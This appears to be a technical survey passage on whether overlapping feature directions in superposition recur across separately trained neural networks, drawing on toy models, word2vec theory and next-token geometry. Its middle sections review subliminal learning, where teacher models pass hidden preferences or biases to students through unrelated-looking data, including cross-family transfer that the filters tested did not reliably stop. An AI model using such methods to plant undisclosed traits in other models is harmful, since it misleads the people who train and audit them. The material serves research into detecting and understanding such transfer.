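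They studied adversarial examples, inputs with a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. If *W* is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the readout directions of classes *j* and *k*, the most effective small change for turning an answer of *j* into *k* is proportional to *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). This change adjusts the evidence for every class according to how that class's direction overlaps with *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ. Evidence for a third class can therefore change the answer, but only because of interference.

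In networks with 6 to 90 classes, the changes found by an automated search had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random changes. Stevinson and colleagues also applied changes designed for one network to others. The success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more similar.

Networks can solve the same task with different collisions. An intervention designed for one network then rarely works on another, whereas nearly all interventions carry over when the collisions are the same. This effect is far larger than the 2.6-point gain for locations on Llama-3.1-8B, although changes optimised for a small network are much more precise than words in a prompt. Stevinson and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers but did not test language models.

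For language models, training one dictionary on several models at once could at least remove the need to match features by their descriptions. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each shared latent stands for a feature in all of them, so one could check whether the cosine between two latents is similar in each model. Joint training might favour features that the models have in common, so the comparison would need a control in which the texts given to the models do not correspond.

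Shared latents also may not have the same effect on the output in every model. *SharedSAE* scored labelled latents on how well the label describes when the latent fires, and these scores had correlations of about 0.92 across models. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which measures whether changing the latent changes the output in the way the label suggests. *SharedSAE* therefore does not treat shared latents as causally equivalent.

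## What does subliminal learning reveal about links shared between models?

Subliminal learning happens when a student language model acquires a trait of a teacher model from data that appears unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that favours owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. This requires two compatible links: the teacher's preference for owls must change which numbers it writes, and learning to write those numbers must raise the student's preference for owls.

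Subliminal learning can test for shared links without using an SAE or matching latents between models. A teacher's preference for an animal should pass to a separately trained student if both models have the same links between numbers and animals, but the student should learn only the numbers if those links are accidents of one training run. However, a collision is only one of several things that could link a number to an animal.

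### The original finding and shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student reliably learned the trait in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. But Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that a student did not learn the trait when its base model differed from the teacher's.

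Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this failure. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to them, but never away. An approximation used by Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows why. Suppose that training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that still has the starting weights and learns to match these outputs under a squared-error loss moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is

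Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which cannot be negative. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, and the inner product can have either sign.

This argument doesn't require feature directions to overlap. Cloud and colleagues illustrated it with small image classifiers that had a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student could then recognise digits far better than chance, despite never training on images of them. When Madl repeated the experiment with a student that had different starting weights, the student's accuracy stayed at chance. Transfer between two copies of the same model is weak evidence of a collision, because the shared weights may be enough to explain it.

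### Token entanglement

Another explanation, called token entanglement, does involve overlap. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the text vector. Suppose all output vectors have length 1, and those of "owl" and "087" have a cosine of 0.3. If training moves the text vector along the output vector of "owl" far enough to raise the score of "owl" by 2, the score of "087" rises by 0.6. The odds of "087" against a token with no such overlap increase by a factor of about 1.8. The same happens in reverse, so a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

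According to Amjith and colleagues' summary, Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the model has dimensions, so some output vectors must overlap, as feature directions must in superposition.

Madl tested how closely such side effects follow the overlaps. The teacher was a copy of Pythia-410M fine-tuned to give a high probability to one token, such as "seven". The student, another copy, was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but the training loss left out "seven". The student's probability of "seven" on new prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Across all other tokens, those with output vectors more similar to that of "seven" tended to increase more in score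 (rank correlation +0.44).

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, but interventions give stronger evidence. When Madl also removed the target token's 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbours from the loss, the target's final probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, respectively. Removing the same number of random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. Making the target's output vector orthogonal to those of its neighbours also almost eliminated the transfer, but an edit of the same size in random directions did not.

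The tokens that rose most along with "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six". For "owl", they included other spellings of the word and "eagle". The experiment shows that overlap between output vectors can carry a preference, but the overlap is mainly between related words. Madl also tested number sequences, using a favourite digit as the trait, and found a much smaller effect. The digit's probability rose to 0.017 on average, about 110 times its starting value, and removing the overlap with its neighbours eliminated the gain. Of the 40 nearest neighbours, 36 were also numbers, so this result doesn't show a link between unrelated concepts either. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main cause of subliminal learning from number sequences.

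Such links might pass a topic from teacher to student without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of the cat-hating teacher and 8% for the original model. The result depended on the topic, though. Students named the colour crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it, but in 3% when their teacher hated it.

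### The nearest output vectors recur across models

Madl compared each target token's 40 nearest neighbours in Pythia-410M with its 40 nearest neighbours in a version trained on text without duplicates. The average Jaccard similarity (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists) was 0.66, or about 32 shared neighbours out of 40. Random tokens gave 0.00.

Madl describes the two Pythia models as having the same seed, so comparing Pythia with RedPajama-INCITE-3B is more informative. The similarity was 0.68, even though RedPajama shares only Pythia's tokenizer and differs in training data, seed, architecture and size. Preferences also passed from a Pythia teacher to a RedPajama student about as strongly as between copies of Pythia, with average final probabilities of 0.58 and 0.53.

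Large overlaps between output vectors can therefore recur across separate training runs, closely enough to have the same side effects. This is stronger evidence than similar angles alone, because it shows that an intervention in one model has a predictable effect in another. But the neighbours that recur are mostly words with related meanings, as with the car makers near "Nissan" in GPT-2.

### Varying one shared property at a time

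Animals and three-digit numbers have no obvious relation, so they are a better test of accidental links. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used them to find out what a teacher and a student must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. The study varied the initialisation (the random starting weights), the order of the training data, the corpus, the size and the architecture.

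For the first two properties, Tang and colleagues used PolyPythia, a suite of Pythia models trained from different seeds. Some of its 160-million-parameter models have the same initialisation as the original but a different data order, while others differ in both. A third group should differ only in initialisation, but they found that the released models' weights exactly matched the original's after the first training step, so they trained two replacements with different initialisations. To vary the corpus, they used billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a suite of OLMo models trained on different text collections. DataDecide models with the same seed share their initialisation even if their corpora differ.

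In the main experiments, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and they trained a student on 10,000 of these continuations. They measured the probability the student gave that animal on 50 new prompts. Each student had a matched control trained with the same settings on numbers from a teacher without the added preference.

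Transfer between different models occurred only with some training settings, so an average over all settings could hide it. Tang and colleagues therefore counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same animal and pair of models did. To estimate how many would do so by chance, they randomly reassigned the control label among runs with the same student settings 20,000 times, recounting each time.

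| What teacher and student share | Runs that are exceedances | 95th percentile by chance | Median gain among exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 |
| Initialisation, not data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not initialisation | 16% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 |
| Initialisation, not corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.1 |
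| Corpus, not initialisation | 48% | 6% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 5% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 |

*Gains are in percentage points over the matched control. The chance percentages are calculated from the counts that Tang and colleagues report.*

Every row has more exceedances than chance would produce, so none of the shared properties is necessary for transfer. The gains were also specific to the teacher's preferred animal. When a preference for dogs passed from another model to Pythia-160M, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points on average, while none of the probabilities for the nine other animals tested rose by more than 0.1 points.

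### How much of the link is specific to one training run?

Gains are far smaller between different models than between copies of one model. In Pythia, the median gain falls from 35.3 points to 0.8 when teacher and student share neither initialisation nor data order, and the 0.8 includes only the 19% of students that beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

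The difference between 1.9 and 0.8 is not evidence that sharing data order helps, because dogs, which produced the largest gains, account for about half of the exceedances in the first of these rows but only a fifth in the second. For dogs alone, the difference reverses, with a median of 3.3 points for shared data order and 5.6 when neither data order nor initialisation was shared. In matched comparisons that included all runs, Tang and colleagues found no advantage from sharing data order alone. Sharing the initialisation did help, raising average transfer for dogs by about 7 points compared with sharing neither.

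In OLMo, the median gain was higher with a shared corpus (3.4 points) than with a shared initialisation (2.1 points), but the difference was not statistically significant in matched comparisons, and the shared-corpus result comes from only three pairs of models. Unlike in Pythia, sharing the initialisation gave no detectable advantage over sharing neither the initialisation nor the corpus.

Transfer can be weaker than between copies even when two models share both initialisation and data order. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original initialisation, data order and nominal settings, but on different hardware. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initialisation but different data orders. Small numerical differences during training were apparently enough to weaken the links considerably.

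Transfer could also be weak because models vary in how well they transmit or acquire a preference. When Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different stages of one training run, some made good teachers but poor students. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. A student may therefore fail to acquire a preference even if its links match the teacher's. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop in the table, because nearly all the fully trained Pythia models could pass a preference to copies of themselves.

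The results suggest that most of the link between animals and numbers is specific to one training run, while a small part recurs across runs. That would fit a mixture of accidental and shared collisions, but Tang and colleagues did not measure the cosines involved.

### Number frequencies carry much of the signal

A biased teacher may write certain numbers more often or arrange them in certain patterns. To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. They then took lists from a model without the added preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists contained no information about order or about which number followed which prompt.

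In Pythia, students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced, depending on the animal and the model. In OLMo, they acquired only 5% to 36%. In similar tests, Cloud and colleagues (on GPT-4.1 nano) and Schrodi and colleagues (on Qwen and Gemma) found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

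Which numbers were frequent also mattered. When Tang and colleagues reassigned the same frequencies to different numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons. Particular numbers are thus linked to particular animals, as token entanglement predicts.

However, much of the effect could arise without overlap between directions in superposition. In these tests, teacher and student were copies of the same model, so a student could match the teacher's frequencies by making a similar change to the same weights, as the theorem describes. Associations in the training text could also link some numbers to some animals.

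Comparing output vectors would help distinguish these explanations. One could take the numbers a biased teacher generates unusually often and measure how strongly their output vectors overlap with the animal's in several separately trained students. If shared collisions transmit the preference, students with larger overlaps should acquire a stronger preference.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

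Tang and colleagues found much broader transfer when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its written numbers. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. A filter excluded continuations that mentioned the target animal or related words. Every Pythia student in the four conditions from the table developed a stronger preference than its control, and students that were copies of the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families.

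This is weaker evidence of shared links than it looks, because the teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary. Even if no text mentions a bear, the student learns the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, so it can acquire the preference directly, without any link from unrelated tokens.

To test how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M dropped sharply but stayed above the control level. Almost none remained when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. They could not rule out that the remaining transfer came from other words related to bears.

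In Madl's experiments, preferences still transferred after a similar removal, even between different models, but Madl usually removed only the target token from the loss and left in closely related tokens. When Madl also removed those, transfer within Pythia nearly vanished too. In both studies, words with related meanings seem to transmit most of the preference when a student learns from probabilities, so these results provide little evidence about collisions between unrelated concepts.

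### Transfer between model families through natural text

Two other studies from 2026 report that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary language. Aden-Ali and colleagues, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select existing data instead of having a teacher write it. They start with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and have a teacher score each pair with and without an instruction such as to love owls. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, the score of a pair is

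[log *p*(preferred | prompt, instruction) − log *p*(rejected | prompt, instruction)] − [log *p*(preferred | prompt) − log *p*(rejected | prompt)].

A high score means the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A student trained on the pairs that score highest after an adjustment for length acquires the trait without seeing the instruction. Many weak associations can add up even if no single answer reveals the trait. The effect reaches students from other model families, though Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, describe this transfer as weak.

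Draganov and colleagues had biased teacher models write answers for an open-ended task, such as replying concisely, and removed all explicit mentions of the bias. Training on the resulting text could still transfer the bias between model families such as Gemma and GPT, and none of the filters they tested reliably prevented this.

The text may still contain traces of the topic that any language model could pick up. Jürß and Liò averaged the text embeddings of all answers in such a dataset, subtracted the average for answers from unbiased models, and searched a large vocabulary for the words nearest to the difference. This method identified the topic with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.83 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when the unbiased answers came from a copy of the same teacher, and 0.46 when they had to come from other models.

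For a dataset biased towards Catholicism, the nearest words included "spirituality", "compassion" and "dignity". For one that GPT-4.1 wrote with a bias towards the United Kingdom, they included "telly" and "bloke". A student from another family could learn these associations as it would from any other text, even if it shared none of the teacher's collisions.

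## Does the training text decide which concepts collide?

Separately trained language models start from different random weights but learn from similar text. In most collections of English text, for example, passages that mention Christmas often mention December too. If such regularities determine which feature directions overlap, the same collisions should appear in every model trained on enough text with similar statistics.

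### Correlated features in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared dimensions in their toy networks. This suggested that training runs don't group features at random in polysemantic neurons. If they did, the researchers reasoned, comparing models would reveal which neurons are polysemantic.

The experiments used correlated and anti-correlated sets of artificial features. The features in a correlated set are always present or absent together, though their strengths vary independently. Fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals are a rough real-world equivalent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is present at a time.

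When they had enough room, the networks kept correlated features at right angles, which avoids the errors that *city* and *French* caused when both were present. With less room, they placed correlated features close together, with positive overlap. With even less, they merged the features into one direction, which kept what the features had in common and lost the difference. Anti-correlated features tended to overlap, especially with a negative cosine, which does no harm if only one of them is ever present.

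How often features were active also mattered. Six features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon when they were rarely active, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the members of each pair merged, until the network reached the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

Correlations can narrow the possible collisions without determining which ones occur. In another experiment, two correlated sets of three features had to share three dimensions. Training tended to produce three pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with one feature from each set in every pair. Six features can form three pairs in 15 ways, and six of those ways pair only features from different sets. If two training runs each ended in one of those six at random, a pair from one run would have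 a 1/3 chance of recurring in the other, compared with 1/5 if all 15 were equally likely. Collisions could then recur more often than randomly shuffling all six features would predict, even though nothing in the data favours any individual pair.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with words. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each chunk, they recorded which of 10,000 frequent words it contained, leaving out words such as prepositions. This record, called a bag of words, ignores word order and repetition. They trained an autoencoder to compress the 10,000 zeros and ones into a much shorter vector and reconstruct them through a ReLU. Each word is a feature with a known direction, so the Gram matrix can be computed without an SAE.

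The network's reconstruction of word *i* is

ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is its direction, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The sum runs over all other words and represents the interference. With unrelated features, this sum is only noise. But a chunk that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive overlap between the two words adds useful evidence. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

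When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it as about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test chunks that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal for it. "Beatles" depended even more on its context. The network hardly reconstructed it when it appeared alone, but explained more than half of its variance across the test chunks.

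The same mechanism arranges the months in a circle. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the first two principal components of the months' directions place them in calendar order. "Christmas" lies near "December", and "summer" lies near the months it occurs with. A chunk that contains all twelve months gives little information about the season, and the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

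### The same text gives different collisions at different widths

Constructive interference is most useful when the network has few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues showed this with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension, so none collided.

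When twelve feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. When features are arranged in opposite pairs, any two are either opposite or orthogonal. Networks trained on identical data can therefore have very different collisions if their widths differ.

The bag-of-words networks changed more gradually. Words clustered clearly by meaning in 200 dimensions and more weakly in 800, though weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored the clusters. As width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal before the Roman numerals, which are rarer and kept their ordered arrangement at larger widths. A wider model might therefore lose the collisions between its most frequent concepts first.

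In one network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard. Recovering another 4,073 words required a non-linear decoder. The network therefore used both constructive interference and the filtering seen in the earlier toy networks, and most recoverable words needed the filtering.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles when they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also found them in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had occurred so far in a text. This is evidence that the general arrangement recurs, but the cosines between individual features could still differ. A precise test would be to train several bag-of-words networks with different seeds or corpora and compare their Gram matrices, which can be compared directly because "December" is the same feature in every network.

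### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows when the data determine a collision. Suppose a network without a ReLU has to store three features, *December*, *Christmas* and *dog*, in two dimensions, using the same directions to write and read them. Each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. *December* and *Christmas* have a correlation of 0.6, and *dog* is independent of both.

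The best solution is PCA. The combination in which *December* and *Christmas* rise together has a variance of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, *dog* has a variance of 1, and the difference between *December* and *Christmas* has a variance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The network therefore keeps the first two and discards the third. Its Gram matrix is

| | *December* | *Christmas* | *dog* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *December* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
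| *Christmas* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *dog* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reading for *December* is half its own value plus half that of *Christmas*. If both are 1, both readings are 1, which is correct. If *December* is 1 and *Christmas* is 0, both readings are 0.5. The two directions each have a squared length of 0.5, so their inner product of 0.5 gives a cosine of 1. The directions have merged, like those of the correlated pairs in the toy networks. The months stay distinct because the twelve features share two main patterns of variation, and each month has its own combination of the two.

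Every training run that reaches the best solution ends with this Gram matrix. The weights can differ by a rotation, which changes what each neuron responds to but not which features collide.

If the three features are instead independent with equal variance, the network loses a variance of 1 whichever direction it discards. If that direction is the unit vector *u*, the inner product between features *i* and *j* is −*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ, so the collisions depend entirely on the arbitrary choice of *u*.

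| Discarded direction | Variance lost | Resulting collisions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | None, but *dog* is missing |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 | *December* and *Christmas*, cosine 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | *December* and *Christmas*, cosine −1 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1 | All three pairs, cosine −0.5 |

With a ReLU, if the three features are rare and equally important, the best arrangement is the last one, which is the triangle from the earlier example. All three pairs then collide in every run, even if the features are uncorrelated. With four such features, which ones form opposite pairs is again arbitrary.

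### Which collisions should recur?

The example suggests that collisions between concepts that often occur together should recur across seeds if the models have similar widths. Collisions between independent concepts should recur only by chance, unless symmetry allows only one arrangement. Most of the nearest output vectors that Madl found in both Pythia and RedPajama belonged to words with related meanings, which fits the first prediction.

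Weak correlations complicate this division. In the example, even a correlation of 0.01 between *December* and *Christmas* breaks the tie, and the best solution gives them a cosine of 1, or −1 if the correlation is −0.01. A very small difference between two corpora could reverse a collision. But the best solution only reduces the lost variance from 1 to 0.99, so training may stop before the network finds it.

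The frequency of an unrelated concept can also determine whether two correlated ones collide. A feature that is present with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and in the original example, if the variance of *dog* fell below 0.4, the network would discard *dog* and store *December* and *Christmas* at right angles.

Some weak correlations between concepts arise by chance in a particular corpus. Suppose two independent concepts each appear in one passage in 10,000. In a billion passages, they should appear together about 10 times, give or take 3. Models trained on the same corpus would learn from the same chance excess or shortage, while models trained on another corpus would not. If a collision between unrelated concepts recurred across seeds but not across corpora, that would suggest a chance correlation in the training text caused it.

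Anti-correlation does little to determine which rare concepts share a dimension. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a model can reuse dimensions for unrelated concepts that almost never occur together, but most pairs of rare concepts almost never occur together. If two concepts each appear in 0.1% of passages and never in the same one, their correlation is only −0.001, compared with 0 if they were independent. A vast number of pairs would therefore be almost equally good candidates for sharing a dimension.

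### From word counts to angles

For simple models of word meaning, researchers can calculate the Gram matrix directly from the text. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied word2vec, a method that gives each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. They start with a table of how often words *i* and *j* occur together:

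*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The entry is 0 for independent words, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never appear together.

In a simplified version of word2vec, training minimises the squared difference between this table and the Gram matrix of the word vectors. With *d* dimensions, the best fit keeps the *d* strongest patterns in the table, which are its top eigenvectors. Starting from very small random weights, the model learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. The random start affects only the rotation of the vectors, so every training run should end with the same cosines between them.

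This result also covers collisions between unrelated words. Two words may have an entry of 0 in the table, but discarding the weaker patterns changes entries throughout the table, so their vectors can still overlap. The text determines that overlap too, as long as the patterns kept are clearly stronger than those discarded. Patterns close to the cut-off may be almost equally strong, and small differences between corpora could then change which ones are kept.

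The derivation approximates word2vec's loss for small vectors and assumes a particular weighting of word pairs, very small starting weights, and smooth training on the statistics of the whole corpus. It also uses the same vector for a word whether that word is being predicted or is part of the context. With 200 dimensions, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model completed 65.1% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", nearly matching word2vec's 68.0%.

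Using one vector per word matters for collisions. If words and contexts have separate vectors, the loss allows the same stretching as in the last layer of a language model, and the text alone no longer determines the cosines.

### Why the months form a circle even without each other

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this theory to derive the circular arrangement of the months. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. In a table of these values, each row is then a shifted copy of the row before, so the table's patterns are waves around the calendar. The strongest two are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Together they place the months on a circle, and faster, weaker waves add ripples to the circle. The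 predicted shape matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B.

The circle did not depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues reset every table entry for a pair of months to the value for independent words, word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the original statistics. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The 2026 paper explains this by showing that the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the deletion affects only 144 entries.

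Two concepts can therefore overlap because they appear with the same third concepts, even if they never appear together. Some of the apparently unrelated pairs that Gong and colleagues found in two models may be linked indirectly in this way. A test of the data-statistics explanation would have to use the whole co-occurrence table, because the link could be missing from the count for a single pair.

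Related theories cover other arrangements. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the parallel steps between word vectors that produce analogies, but the steps are almost exactly parallel only if the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the vectors have few dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) considers hierarchies such as animal, dog and terrier. Words farther apart in the hierarchy occur together less often, and wider embeddings capture finer distinctions. The analysis uses only the average co-occurrence at each distance, so it can explain why dogs lie close to other animals but not why one particular animal overlaps with an unrelated concept.

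### Next-token prediction

Language models predict the next token instead of nearby words. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the angles this task produces in the last layer. It starts from a table with a row for each token and a column for each distinct context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise.

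The model has to keep widening the gap between the score of a token that never follows a context and the scores of tokens that do, so that the first token's probability gets close to zero. The part of the scores that creates this gap depends only on the zeros and ones in the table. It grows without limit and eventually dominates the directions of the vectors. How often each token follows a context affects a separate part of the scores, which stays bounded.

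The token vectors therefore approach directions that we can calculate from the table, up to a rotation. To approximate them, we subtract each column's average and take the inner products of the rows, so tokens that follow the same contexts get similar directions. Contexts also converge to the same direction if the same set of tokens follows them. For example, if only "dog" and "cat" ever follow both "She fed the" and "He walked the", the two contexts converge even if "dog" is much more common after the second.

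Models with equal outputs can still differ in these angles, as the discussion of linear maps showed. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of both sets of vectors and let it shrink to zero, which selects one solution up to rotation. They also assume that the network can give each context any vector, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Most real language models, including GPT-2, have fewer dimensions than tokens. The overlaps in this theory come from the text rather than from a lack of dimensions, so the theory does not show which additional collisions a lack of dimensions would cause.

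The predicted angles resembled those of a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. The text had only about 400 distinct contexts, many of which occurred repeatedly. In a large corpus, most long contexts occur only once, so the table would list a single next token for each. A model trained on such a corpus has to generalise across similar contexts, and the theory does not explain how it does this. A follow-up, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), finds that broader concepts correspond to the principal components of the same table after centring.

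### Features that depend on context

These theories explain angles between words, or between contexts in the last layer. Most collisions of interest involve features that a model computes in earlier layers, and word counts do not directly provide the statistics of those features. For example, a word2vec model has one vector for "May" the month and "may" the verb. This disturbs the circle of months so much that Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they calculated the circle's main directions. In a language model, a prompt can make clear that "May" is a month, and the months' arrangement then becomes more circular from layer to layer. The 2026 paper does not explain this process.

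Some similarities in Gemma 2 2B came from how it splits text into tokens. Among the names of US states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. These overlaps could recur in models with the same tokenizer but might not in models with a different one.

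A task can also produce geometry without any correlation in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe could recover the positions of cities left out of the probe's training with an *R*² of 0.98. Removing the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else reduced it only to 93%. Two such networks could learn the same map because the task requires one, even though no pair of cities occurs more often than any other.

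To test the data-statistics explanation in deeper layers, one could count how often each pair of SAE latents is active together in one language model, then check whether these counts predict the cosine between the matching pair of latents in another model. The comparison would need to control for false collisions that SAEs can create from correlated features.

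## What do geometry and the training procedure add?

Given the training text, a rare concept could overlap with any of many other concepts almost equally well, so something else must determine which of them it overlaps with. The width of a layer determines how much overlap there must be. The starting weights and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) can determine which arrangement a network ends up with.

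### The minimum overlap does not determine the partners

The Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be. Shi and colleagues give a related bound on the sum of the squared overlaps. For *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, the squared cosines of all ordered pairs of different vectors add up to at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d*. This follows from the Gram matrix, which has 1 in every diagonal entry. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to *n*, and at most *d* of them can be non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those *d* eigenvalues are equal, which gives *n*²/*d*. This is also the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the *n* diagonal entries gives the bound.

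For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the minimum is 28,672. If this total were spread equally over all 8.4 million pairs, each pair would have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But the total would be the same if the features lay on 512 perpendicular lines, eight to a line. Then 14,336 pairs would have a cosine of 1 or −1, and all other pairs would have a cosine of 0. This arrangement would be useless for storing features, but it shows that very different lists of collisions can have the same total.

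Random directions have, on average, only about 14% more total overlap than the minimum, so a network can't reduce overlap much by arranging these features carefully. Shi and colleagues note that such bounds do not predict which arrangement training produces.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied how a network divides its dimensions among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

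*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, one with a single opposite partner of equal length has 1/2, and each feature in a triangle has 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most *d*.

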